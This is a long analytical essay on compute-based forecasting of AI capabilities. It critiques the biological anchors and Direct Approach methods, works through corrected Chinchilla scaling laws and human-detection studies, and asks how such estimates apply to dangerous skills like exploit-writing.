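David Roodman, who reviewed Cotra's draft in 2020, wanted to combine the anchors instead of averaging them. In a passage quoted in *Roodman’s thoughts on biological anchors*, he proposes a model with two levels of training. The inner level is a single training run, or one animal growing up. The outer level is researchers trying different designs, or evolution. Readers replied that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what transformative AI will require, so it makes sense to give each a probability. That is a reasonable defence of her averaging, but Roodman's two levels are still helpful for a learned skill. The outer level is largely shared, since a company training a model to hack can use designs and methods that researchers developed for other purposes. Most of what is specific to hacking happens at the inner level, which the lifetime anchor measures.

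To use that anchor, an analyst would have to state whether training starts from nothing or from a general model, and find out how long people take to learn the skill from the same starting point. The analyst would also have to replace the thousandfold adjustment with a factor measured on a system that has already learned a similar skill using methods from the same date.

The brain's rate of computation then drops out. Suppose exploit-writing resembles StarCraft in how well machines learn it relative to people, and takes 20,000 hours of human practice instead of 6,000. Scaling up AlphaStar's compute gives:

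10^23 × (20,000 / 6,000) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The answer is the same whether the brain runs at 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP per second, because the rate cancels between the measured factor and the new estimate. The method therefore compares the training compute of two machines, scaled by human practice time. It assumes that training compute rises in proportion to practice time, and a single game is not enough evidence to establish that.

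## How the Direct Approach turns loss into compute

The Direct Approach starts from a language model's loss rather than from the brain. It links that loss to the length of text a judge must read to recognise that a model wrote it, and links that length to training compute. The last step of the algebra greatly magnifies any error in the earlier steps.

### From loss to evidence

The part of a model's loss that even a perfect predictor can't avoid is the entropy of the text. The rest is the divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones:

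loss = entropy + divergence

Suppose people answer a question with "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent of the time, while a model gives each word a probability of 50 percent. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.6730 nats and the model's loss is 0.6931 nats, so the divergence is 0.0201 nats.

The divergence is also the rate at which a judge gathers evidence. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a person's answers to many such questions. A "yes" is 1.2 times as likely to come from a person as from the model, and a "no" is 0.8 times as likely, so the judge multiplies the odds by 1.2 or 0.8 after each answer. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which are 0.182 and −0.223. The average gain per answer equals the divergence:

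0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 nats

The judge starts with even odds and stops once 90 percent sure either way, which means odds of nine to one, or 2.197 nats. A well-calibrated judge stops at the right answer nine times in ten and at the wrong one once in ten. The average net evidence at that point is therefore:

0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758 nats

Dividing this by the evidence per answer gives about 87 answers. The method is the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

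In real text, each token depends on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by treating language as a process whose statistics stay constant and can all be estimated from one long enough sample. The average evidence per token then converges to a fixed value, so the same division works. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back in the text.

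The Direct Approach equates the divergence with the reducible loss in the scaling law, which is correct only if the law's irreducible loss, E, equals the true entropy of the text. But E is the loss that one family of models approaches as the models grow. If those models can't learn some regularity in human writing, E includes the resulting loss, and a judge who notices the regularity will recognise the model's text sooner than the formula predicts.

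Another problem is that developers measure loss on human text, so it gives the average evidence only when a person wrote what the judge is reading. When a model wrote it, the average evidence is the reverse divergence, taken over the model's text. In the yes-or-no example the two are almost equal (0.0201 and 0.0204), but they differ more if the model overuses something that people seldom write. Suppose "crucial" is one word in a thousand for people and one in a hundred for a model that is otherwise perfect. The divergence is then 0.0067 nats over human text and 0.0141 over the model's, about twice as much. The paper's formulas contain both directions, but a scaling law gives only the divergence over human text. Using that value for both is reasonable for a model that is slightly wrong everywhere, and less so for one that makes rare but obvious mistakes.

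### k-performance and the slowdown factor

A model's k-performance is the average number of tokens a judge must see to distinguish its text from a human's with a set level of confidence. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to distinguish from another grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program must play at about grandmaster level.

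People extract less from a text than an ideal judge does. The slowdown factor, S, is the number of times more text they need. One way to picture a slowdown of 50 is that the judge adds only a fiftieth of the true evidence after each token. Another is that the judge misses 49 clues out of 50 and makes perfect use of the remaining one. Both give the same average, so for a model with reducible loss R and a confidence of 90 percent:

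k = S × 1.758 / R

### A worked example

Chinchilla, the model after which people named Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The law as first published has A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives:

Parameter term: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

Data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

Reducible loss: about 0.247 nats

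An ideal judge would therefore need 1.758 / 0.247, or about 7 tokens, to recognise Chinchilla's text with 90 percent confidence. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 380 tokens, roughly a few paragraphs. The 7-token figure is very rough, because an average over long texts may not hold over so few tokens.

To find the compute for a chosen k, the calculation runs backwards. Suppose a model must pass for human over 21,000 tokens, with the same judge:

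R = 53 × 1.758 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats

The cheapest way to reach this loss is to split it between the two terms of the law in the proportion β to α, so that the parameter term contributes 45 percent and the data term 55 percent. (The formula for this split in the paper lacks an exponent of 1/(α + β).) The size of the model and its dataset follow:

N = (406.4 / 0.00200)^(1/0.34) ≈ 4 × 10^15 parameters

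D = (410.7 / 0.00243)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.7 × 10^18 tokens

Training compute: 6 × N × D ≈ 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP

That is about a hundred million times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. The largest models that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the law had a little over 16 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens. The calculation assumes that the same curve holds for a model 250,000 times larger trained on about nine million times as much data.

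### Why small errors become large ones

Reducible loss falls slowly as compute grows, so compute rises steeply as the target loss falls. At the cheapest split, compute is proportional to R raised to the power −(1/α + 1/β). Since R is proportional to S / k, this means:

Training compute ∝ (k / S)^6.5

Doubling the required length of text multiplies the compute estimate by about 90, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the estimate by about three million. Raising the slowdown factor lowers the estimate at the same rate. A judge who is ten times slower divides it by about three million, because a slower judge accepts text from a much worse model as human.

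To estimate training compute to within two orders of magnitude, the span of the thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty, an analyst would have to know k / S to within a factor of two. In Cotra's formula, a 13-fold error in model size changes the compute estimate by as much.

The compute estimate also depends heavily on the judge's confidence level. A judge who must be 99 percent sure needs 4.503 nats of evidence instead of 1.758. If k stays at 21,000 tokens, the model can have a loss 2.6 times higher, and the estimate falls by a factor of about 460, even though the model and its task are unchanged. A value of k is therefore meaningful only together with the confidence level its author had in mind.

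### The corrected scaling law

The published law was also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a graph, and found that the published constants fit them badly. The fit was poor because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too much and their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the second problem.

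The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The two constants in the data term changed most. B is about five times as large as before, and the higher β means that loss falls faster with more data than the original law predicted. Repeating the worked example gives:

| | First published law | Corrected law |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 nats | 0.157 nats |
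| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 7 | 11 |
| Tokens a judge with a slowdown of 53 needs | 380 | 590 |
| Power of k / S | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Training compute for 21,000 tokens | 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP |

The correction makes Chinchilla's text only about 1.5 times as hard to recognise, but it lowers the estimated compute for 21,000 tokens by a factor of 400. Rounding the constants caused most of the visible misfit to the data, but it explains little of this drop, because the estimate is still about 6 × 10^34 FLOP with Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants.

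Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of the 245 data points, which came from models with very little training data for their size and fitted the curve poorly. Using the constants their appendix gives for all 245 points lowers the estimate twentyfold, to about 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, saw the same pattern in 2024 when it reran the Direct Approach's forecasting code. The corrected law made the forecast date of transformative AI earlier, and including the five points made it much earlier still.

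The floor of the curve is uncertain too. Its standard error is 0.03 nats, about seven times the reducible loss of 0.0044 that the example requires. Suppose a developer trains a model until its measured loss is 0.0044 above the estimated floor, but the true floor is 0.03 lower. The model's divergence is then 0.034 nats, and the judge will recognise its text after about 2,700 tokens instead of 21,000. The developer couldn't detect this error from the loss alone.

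Epoch AI's interactive version of the model tries to allow for errors in the law by drawing each exponent from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Changing the data exponent alone by one standard deviation in either direction gives estimates for the worked example ranging from about 2 × 10^32 to 10^39 FLOP. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because the model draws the exponents independently of A and B. In a fit to real data, a different exponent would come with a different B that kept the curve close to the observed losses.

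*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice on dividing compute between parameters and data, about 20 tokens per parameter, holds up well. The Direct Approach depends on the exact loss of models far larger than anyone has trained, which is harder to establish. The fitted curve may have the wrong shape at that scale. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on several sets of training runs. For runs far outside the data used for fitting, the Chinchilla formula's prediction error was about six times larger than the newer formula's in one test and only slightly larger in another.

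### Where k and the slowdown factor came from

The values of 21,000 tokens for k and 53 for the slowdown factor are central estimates based on guesses by Epoch AI's staff. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues to estimate both parameters and averaged the answers, using an arithmetic or geometric mean as seemed appropriate. The 15th and 85th percentiles were 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for k, and 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown factor.

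Epoch AI started from the length of a scientific paper when it set the range for k, because it thought AI that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative. It puts a typical paper at 5,600 tokens, about a quarter of its median guess for k. It calls the slowdown factor "perhaps the most subjective of all the parameters", because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges recognise model text.

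The table shows the compute, in FLOP, when one input changes and the other keeps its middle value.

| k (tokens) | Slowdown | First published law | Corrected law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 53 | 1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 3,129 | 53 | 5 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^27 |
| 5,600 | 53 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 141,714 | 53 | 3 × 10^40 | 1 × 10^37 |
| 21,000 | 9.85 | 7 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^36 |
| 21,000 | 289 | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^28 |

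If the model has to pass over the length of one typical paper, instead of the median guess at the required length, the estimate falls by more than three orders of magnitude under either law. If the two inputs are independent, the middle 70 percent of the resulting distribution covers about 14 orders of magnitude under the published law. The distribution's lower end includes amounts of compute developers have already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu adjust the distribution to reflect that transformative AI hasn't arrived. The forecasts changed completely when Convergence Analysis tried other values for the two inputs, none of which seemed wildly implausible to it.

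### Measuring the slowdown factor

In Barnett and Besiroglu's proposed word-by-word reading experiment, volunteers would earn rewards for being quick and for being right about 90 percent of the time, and would practise until experienced. The researchers would then compare the average length of text the volunteers uncovered with the length an ideal judge would need, which can be calculated from the model's divergence. Repeating the test with different models would show whether the slowdown is constant, as the method assumes.

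An exact answer would narrow the range only from 14 orders of magnitude to about 11, because k would still be a guess. But the experiment would also help because it uses a model whose size and training data are known. Suppose volunteers need 400 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's text. If their slowdown is constant, a model whose text goes unrecognised for 21,000 tokens must have a reducible loss 52.5 times lower than Chinchilla's, whatever an ideal judge would do. Training it would take about 8 × 10^34 FLOP under the published law and 3 × 10^33 under the corrected one. These estimates differ by a factor of about 30 instead of 400, because part of the error in Chinchilla's loss cancels out.

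*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment fairly close to this design. The researchers showed people the first 16 tokens of a text, asked whether a person or a machine had written it, and then repeatedly doubled the length, up to 192 tokens. The machine texts came from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Online workers did no better than chance. University students who had first gone through ten examples together were right 71 percent of the time at full length, and the best of them were right 85 percent of the time or more.

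Under the Chinchilla law, a model of that size has a reducible loss of at least 0.39 nats, however much data it trains on, so an ideal judge should be 90 percent sure within five tokens. The students typically weren't that sure after 192 tokens, which suggests a slowdown above 40. This is only a rough estimate, because the law describes models trained on different text, but it makes Epoch AI's median of 53 look plausible and a value near 10 look too low for judges like these.

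Comparing people with a detection program instead of an ideal judge would be misleading. Ippolito and colleagues also trained a classifier on hundreds of thousands of examples, and it reached 79 percent accuracy on 192-token texts drawn directly from the model's probabilities. By that standard, the students, at 71 percent, look only slightly slow. But the classifier was also far from ideal, because an ideal judge would have had more than 70 nats of evidence after 192 tokens and would almost never have been wrong.

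The way a developer draws text from a model also changes the result. When the researchers let GPT-2 choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step, people's accuracy fell to 64 percent and the classifier's rose to 88 percent, even though the model's loss was the same. The formula for k applies only to text drawn directly from the model's probabilities, and companies usually don't run their products that way.

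Practice and motivation help people detect machine-written text. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students read passages one sentence at a time and say when the author changed from a person to a machine. They picked the exact sentence 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Students who received a detailed guide and earned course credit for their scores improved as they played, while a group without the guide or the credit did not.

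### Newer models and the Turing tests of 2025

Skilled readers can still recognise the text of much better models. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often write with AI read 300 articles of roughly 900 tokens each, half of them written by models such as GPT-4o and o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Individually, they identified 93 percent of GPT-4o's articles and mistook about 4 percent of the human articles for AI text. Four people with little experience of writing with AI did about as well as chance on the same articles.

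For experienced readers, then, GPT-4o's k-performance at writing articles was at most about 900 tokens, well below even the low guess of 3,129 for transformative AI. This result can't be converted into a slowdown factor because OpenAI hasn't published the model's reducible loss. The readers' most common clues were words the model often uses, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic sentences, and cheerfully vague endings. Much of that style probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which the scaling law doesn't cover.

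In a Turing test, the judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to chat with both at once. When they told GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knows internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Judges picked it 36 percent of the time when it had only a brief instruction to seem human.

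The median game had eight messages, and the researchers had told the model to keep most replies under five words, so a typical judge may have read only about 20 words from it. The Direct Approach predicts that, with a slowdown of 53, a judge would need hundreds of tokens to recognise even Chinchilla's text. A model could therefore succeed over 20 words with a k-performance far below the length of a scientific paper.

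The 73 percent is harder to reconcile with the method. A slow judge in Barnett and Besiroglu's model learns little from each token but still moves towards the truth on average, so such judges would be right at least half the time. The actual judges moved away from the truth because they had wrong ideas about how people and machines write. No positive slowdown factor can represent this error. The persona also changed the result from a clear failure to a clear success without any additional training compute.

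Longer conversations may give judges an advantage, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested a small model with a billion parameters, told to imitate a person. Judges were right 44 percent of the time after two minutes with the model alone, and 71 percent after five minutes with the model and a person side by side. The second group also took a quiz and could earn a bonus, so the extra time may not explain the difference. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a test by Temtsin and others with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 percent of the time.

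*The Collective Turing Test* (2025), by contrast, found that length had no significant effect on how accurately people told real group discussions from generated ones. Accuracy seemed to rise up to eight messages and then fall. If a judge's evidence accumulated at a steady rate, accuracy should have kept rising.

The Direct Approach also predicts that models with more training compute will be harder to distinguish from humans. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI agents from humans with 72 percent accuracy. Model size made no clear difference, and people did best against the largest model, gpt-oss-20b. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because all the models had been further trained as assistants and the range of sizes was narrow. A fair test would use text from a series of pretrained models of known size, without any assistant training.

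## Applying indistinguishability to a dangerous task

In theory, the Direct Approach gives a compute estimate for any task that a model performs token by token, and Barnett and Besiroglu count this among its key advantages. To apply it to exploit-writing, an analyst would collect examples of experts doing the work, choose the length over which a model must pass for one of them, and use a scaling law to find the compute. The result is an upper bound on onset compute only if four premises hold:

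1. Some body of human text or recorded action embodies the capability.
2. Loss on that text follows a known scaling law.
3. A model that matches the experts for k tokens has their competence.
4. That competence is what makes the system dangerous.

The method suits Barnett and Besiroglu's own example, scientific research, fairly well because researchers publish their results in long papers. Each of the method's premises is harder to defend for a dangerous capability.

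### Finding expert text to imitate

The amount of expert text available depends on the capability. Programmers publish huge amounts of code, and security researchers describe many of the flaws they find. But skilled intruders rarely publish records of their break-ins, and states that ran biological weapons programmes kept most of their notes secret. A new kind of attack has no records because nobody has carried it out.

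A handful of records isn't enough. Suppose an analyst obtains twenty secret documents of 5,600 tokens each, the length of a typical scientific paper, and a model's penalty varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The standard error of the model's average loss is then:

2 / √(20 × 5,600) ≈ 0.006 nats

That is more than the reducible loss of 0.0044 nats allowed for a model that must remain indistinguishable over 21,000 tokens. The true error would be larger, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

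Finished documents also leave out most of the work. A reader of Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* pointed out that the equations describing nature are short, though finding them may take long reasoning. Similarly, an expert can spend weeks writing an exploit of 300 tokens. A log of every command, result and abandoned idea from those weeks would be a better text to imitate. The method can handle such logs, since a series of commands is also a sequence of tokens, but few experts keep them.

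Another reader objected that important new papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model might pass for a scientist by coherently repeating what is already known. Barnett replied that he wants to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that GPT-3.5 was already writing poems that weren't copies of anything. Models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so he was right that they can go beyond their training text. But the method still can't produce an estimate for an attack nobody has carried out, even if a model will one day succeed at it, because there is no human distribution from which to measure the model's divergence.

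### Predicting loss on specialist text

Barnett and Besiroglu took their scaling law from models trained on general internet text, and they warn that it applies only to those models and that data. Barnett wrote that he would love to know how loss scales on scientific tasks but had no data on this.

One of them asked whether developers could keep lowering a model's overall loss with data unrelated to science, without making it a better scientist. They could. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from specialist text, on which the model has a reducible loss of 0.4 nats. Halving that loss would greatly improve the model's predictions of specialist text but lower its overall loss by only 0.0002 nats. The standard error of the loss floor in the corrected Chinchilla law is 150 times as large.

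The remedy is to measure loss on the specialist text itself, as OpenAI has done for code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 base models (models that have had only pretraining) on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

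Pachocki also matched levels of loss to abilities, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively step by step. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-standing open problems.

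The test text was ordinary company code, yet loss on it tracked ability in mathematics and hacking. An analyst without access to secret records might therefore be able to use a legal and plentiful text in place of a dangerous one. But OpenAI matched losses to abilities only after it had built the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but according to 杨 people don't yet have tests for them.

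The code losses aren't a scaling law either, because the trend runs over time and so combines the effects of larger training runs with those of better methods. Mowshowitz mentions two further doubts. The first is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If a new scheme divides the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11 percent higher loss per token. The second comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement because the held-out sample is small.

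The choice of training data can matter more than the design of the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. They compared the models on ten tests, because loss on one fixed text would not be a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer who adds well-chosen specialist documents might therefore reach a capability with much less compute than a scaling law for general text implies.

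Even so, the premise about scaling is the easiest of the four to fix. A laboratory with enough specialist text and a series of models of known size could measure the models' loss on that text and fit a new scaling law within weeks. The law would have to be stated for a particular training mix, and nobody outside the laboratories has the models to do this near the frontier.

### Whether passing for an expert guarantees success

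Barnett argues that successful imitation implies competence, because a model less competent than the experts would produce work with defects that a judge could use to recognise it. How much competence this guarantees depends on how long k is compared with the task.

Suppose experts succeed at a task 90 percent of the time, a model succeeds 10 percent of the time, and their work is otherwise identical. If an expert did the work, one attempt gives an ideal judge an average of:

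0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.758 nats

This is exactly the average amount of evidence the judge needs to become 90 percent sure. A model whose k-performance equals the length of one attempt could therefore fail nine times in ten. If its k-performance is ten times that length, one attempt can differ from an expert's by at most 0.176 nats, so the model must succeed at least 64 percent of the time.

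Human judges make the guarantee much weaker. With a slowdown of 53, a model can pass as an expert for the length of one attempt even though its work differs from an expert's by 93 nats. If the judge mostly misses the differences that decide success, the model might almost never succeed. To restore the 64 percent guarantee, k would have to be 530 times the task's length. Under the first published Chinchilla law, that raises the compute estimate by almost 18 orders of magnitude.

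A model can also have low average loss and still fail at the task, because most tokens are routine. Suppose a 2,000-token program works only if the programmer gets five particular tokens right, as experts always do. The table compares three models.

| Model | Reducible loss on each routine token (nats) | Probability of getting each decisive token right | Average reducible loss (nats) | Chance that the program works |
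|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 50% | 0.052 | 3% |
| B | 0.025 | 50% | 0.027 | 3% |
| C | 0.05 | 99% | 0.050 | 95% |

Model B has about half the loss of model A, which takes about 70 times as much compute under the published scaling law, but B's programs work no more often than A's. Model C has almost the same loss as A, but its programs work 30 times as often. An analyst who saw only the average losses would wrongly conclude that B is more dangerous than C.

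Barnett and Besiroglu partly answer this by letting the judge use tools and take unlimited time. A judge who runs the program finds out at once whether it works, so a model whose programs usually fail can't pass for long. The inference from imitation to competence then holds, but the judge now notices failure much faster than odd style, and no single slowdown factor describes both. The judge is also testing results rather than comparing texts, and an analyst can test results without any theory of imitation.

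Comparisons between people and models show that skill at prediction can differ greatly from competence. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each successive token in passages from the web. They got 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same data. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

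Unfamiliar tokens may account for some of the gap, which was much narrower when the researchers counted only whole words. But guessing the most likely token is also easier for people than the task models are trained on, which is giving a probability to every possible token. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2, and said how likely each was. From these answers, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people have a higher loss than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. People are poor at stating exact probabilities, so the experiment may overestimate their loss.

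The same people could write far more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones. Guessing the next word of a web page can also take more general knowledge than one person remembers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict the next token better than people and still be bad at planning.

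Some of Barnett's readers took results like these as an objection to his method. He answered, correctly, that the method has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens, because it depends on whether a judge can recognise long passages of a model's own writing. The results do rule out measuring how well virologists predict the text of virology papers and taking their loss as the level at which a model becomes as good as a virologist. If virologists are like the players in these experiments, models small enough to run on a laptop passed that level years ago.

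### Ability without a lower loss

A model may also become competent without coming any closer to human text, just as Go programs became competent without playing more like humans. Reinforcement learning makes this common, because developers reward a model for correct results, however it reaches them. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 scores 149 on an index of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models.

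The gains depend on what developers choose to reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reinforcement learning and long reasoning spread. It finds no speed-up on a test that gives models no tools and five attempts to submit working code, possibly because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions. A reader of Barnett's post had expected code and mathematics to advance ahead of other fields because a model can easily try things there and see the results. By the same reasoning, the ability to write exploits is more likely than the ability to give laboratory advice to emerge well before a model's text looks human.

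Pachocki argues that loss is important because later techniques mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. According to 杨, he also thinks GPT-4's ability to reason step by step led directly to OpenAI's reasoning models. If so, a model's loss still limits what reinforcement learning can add to it. But loss and capability are only loosely related, in both directions. In 2026, OpenAI's loss has departed from its earlier trend, while two broad indexes of capability have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how well they use a longer output.

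An upper bound still holds despite this, because a new way to achieve a capability can only lower the compute it needs, but the bound becomes much less useful. The training that turns a text predictor into a capable assistant can also give it a style that practised readers spot quickly, so its k-performance can fall while its abilities grow.

### From competence to danger

When a model acts alone, how dangerous it is depends almost entirely on how competent it is. For example, a model that can do everything a skilled intruder does can break into networks, and one that can do everything a research staff does can automate research.

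A model could imitate expert writing perfectly and still be no help to a novice, because experts write for other experts and leave out what their readers already know. A master baker's recipe may fit on a card, but a beginner whose bread hasn't risen needs someone to ask about the yeast and the temperature of the kitchen, and work out what went wrong. It would be better to test whether a model can imitate a teacher's conversations with beginners. Such conversations exist for baking and for ordinary laboratory courses, and an analyst could use the ones from laboratory courses as a substitute for conversations about the dangerous task. Even then, the danger depends on how much the model raises the novice's chance of success, which isn't a property of the text.

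A helpful answer also needn't sound human. Practised readers recognised 93 percent of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written in Russell and colleagues' experiment, but a correct instruction is equally useful to a reader who knows that a machine wrote it. MIRI noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices. At that time, practised readers could still identify the models' writing within a page or two.

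Using one expert's performance as the standard can also understate the danger. One of Barnett's readers estimated that a model would produce a scientific paper six or seven orders of magnitude faster than people do, so a model that could really do it would be "ridiculously overpowered". A model somewhat worse than a human intruder might still do more damage, because it can work on thousands of targets at once.

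### The same program at 21,000 and 2,000 tokens

Suppose two analysts want to know how much compute it takes to train a model that can write a small firm's accounting software. One counts the whole package, with its tests and manual, and sets k at 21,000 tokens. The other counts only the part that does the accounts and sets k at 2,000. They agree on a slowdown of 53 and a confidence of 90 percent. Under the first published law, their estimates differ by a factor of:

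(21,000 / 2,000)^6.513 ≈ 4.5 million

The estimate falls by more than six orders of magnitude, from 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP to about 2.5 × 10^28. Under the corrected law, it falls from 2.8 × 10^32 to about 5 × 10^26, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. One analyst would conclude that such a model is far out of reach, and the other that companies can already train it, though they disagree only about what to count as the output. Every number in the calculation would be the same if the software broke into networks instead of keeping accounts, because the calculation doesn't measure what the program does or how hard it is to write.

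After retargeting, researchers can still measure k by finding how many tokens a given judge needs to distinguish a model's text from human text, for a chosen kind of text and confidence level. But k no longer means much as a requirement, because no particular length of text corresponds to being able to write an exploit or rescue a failed experiment. Length is an unreliable guide to difficulty, since a long output can be mostly routine and a hard task can have a short one.

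The slowdown factor can be measured for any task where people can compare human and machine examples, but a value measured on one task can't be assumed for another. Students reading stories may have a slowdown above 40, but we can't infer from this how quickly a security researcher would recognise machine-written code. Measuring that would require repeating the reading experiment with specialists and specialist text, using a model whose loss on that text is known. The experiment is impossible for an attack that nobody has carried out, because there are no human examples to compare.

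The judge's role changes most. For exploit-writing, running the code is a better test than having anyone read it, and it shows whether the exploit works rather than whether it resembles a human's. For research, an experienced scientist can still judge whether a long piece of work could have come from a colleague, so the original method fits automated AI research best. For help to novices, the relevant measure is whether the novice succeeds, so a reader's opinion of the text counts for little.

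## Estimating weaker capabilities from a compute gap or from test scores

If an analyst finds that one step of a compute model fails for a dangerous capability, they can replace that step and keep the rest. One option is to start from the estimated training compute for AI that can do all mental work and subtract a fixed gap for weaker AI. Another is to measure how scores on a test of dangerous skills rise with compute and extend the curve.

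### A gap below full automation

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, examined how quickly AI would go from readily performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to performing practically all of them as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

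He uses "effective FLOP gap" for the ratio of the training compute needed for full automation to that needed for 20 percent automation. He measures both in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. His median for full automation is 10^36 FLOP, from the same distribution that Cotra used. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, which puts 20 percent automation at 10^32 FLOP. He considers a gap of about one to eight orders plausible, which would put 20 percent automation between 10^28 and 10^35 FLOP.

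| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the AI of 2023 | A training run 300 times larger would still not reach 20 percent | Below 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Crossing the gap takes two more jumps like the one between them | About 5 |
| Brain size | A brain ten times larger would add about 120 IQ points | About 2 |
| Horizon length | Some tasks need seconds of experience per data point, others a month | Above 5 |
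| Difficulty of automating part of a job | AI that can take over part of a job can nearly do all of it | Smaller |

The upper limit of nine comes from multiplying the largest run he considered, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, by 300 and comparing the result with 10^36. (He puts that run itself 7.5 orders of magnitude below 10^36, but his figures are 11.5 apart.) GPT-3's training took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, so two more such jumps multiply compute by 90,000. The brain-based estimate extrapolates a long way from a weak correlation. People with 10 percent larger brains score about five IQ points higher, and 24 such increases make a brain ten times as large. If a model ten times larger also needs ten times the data, its training takes a hundred times the compute.

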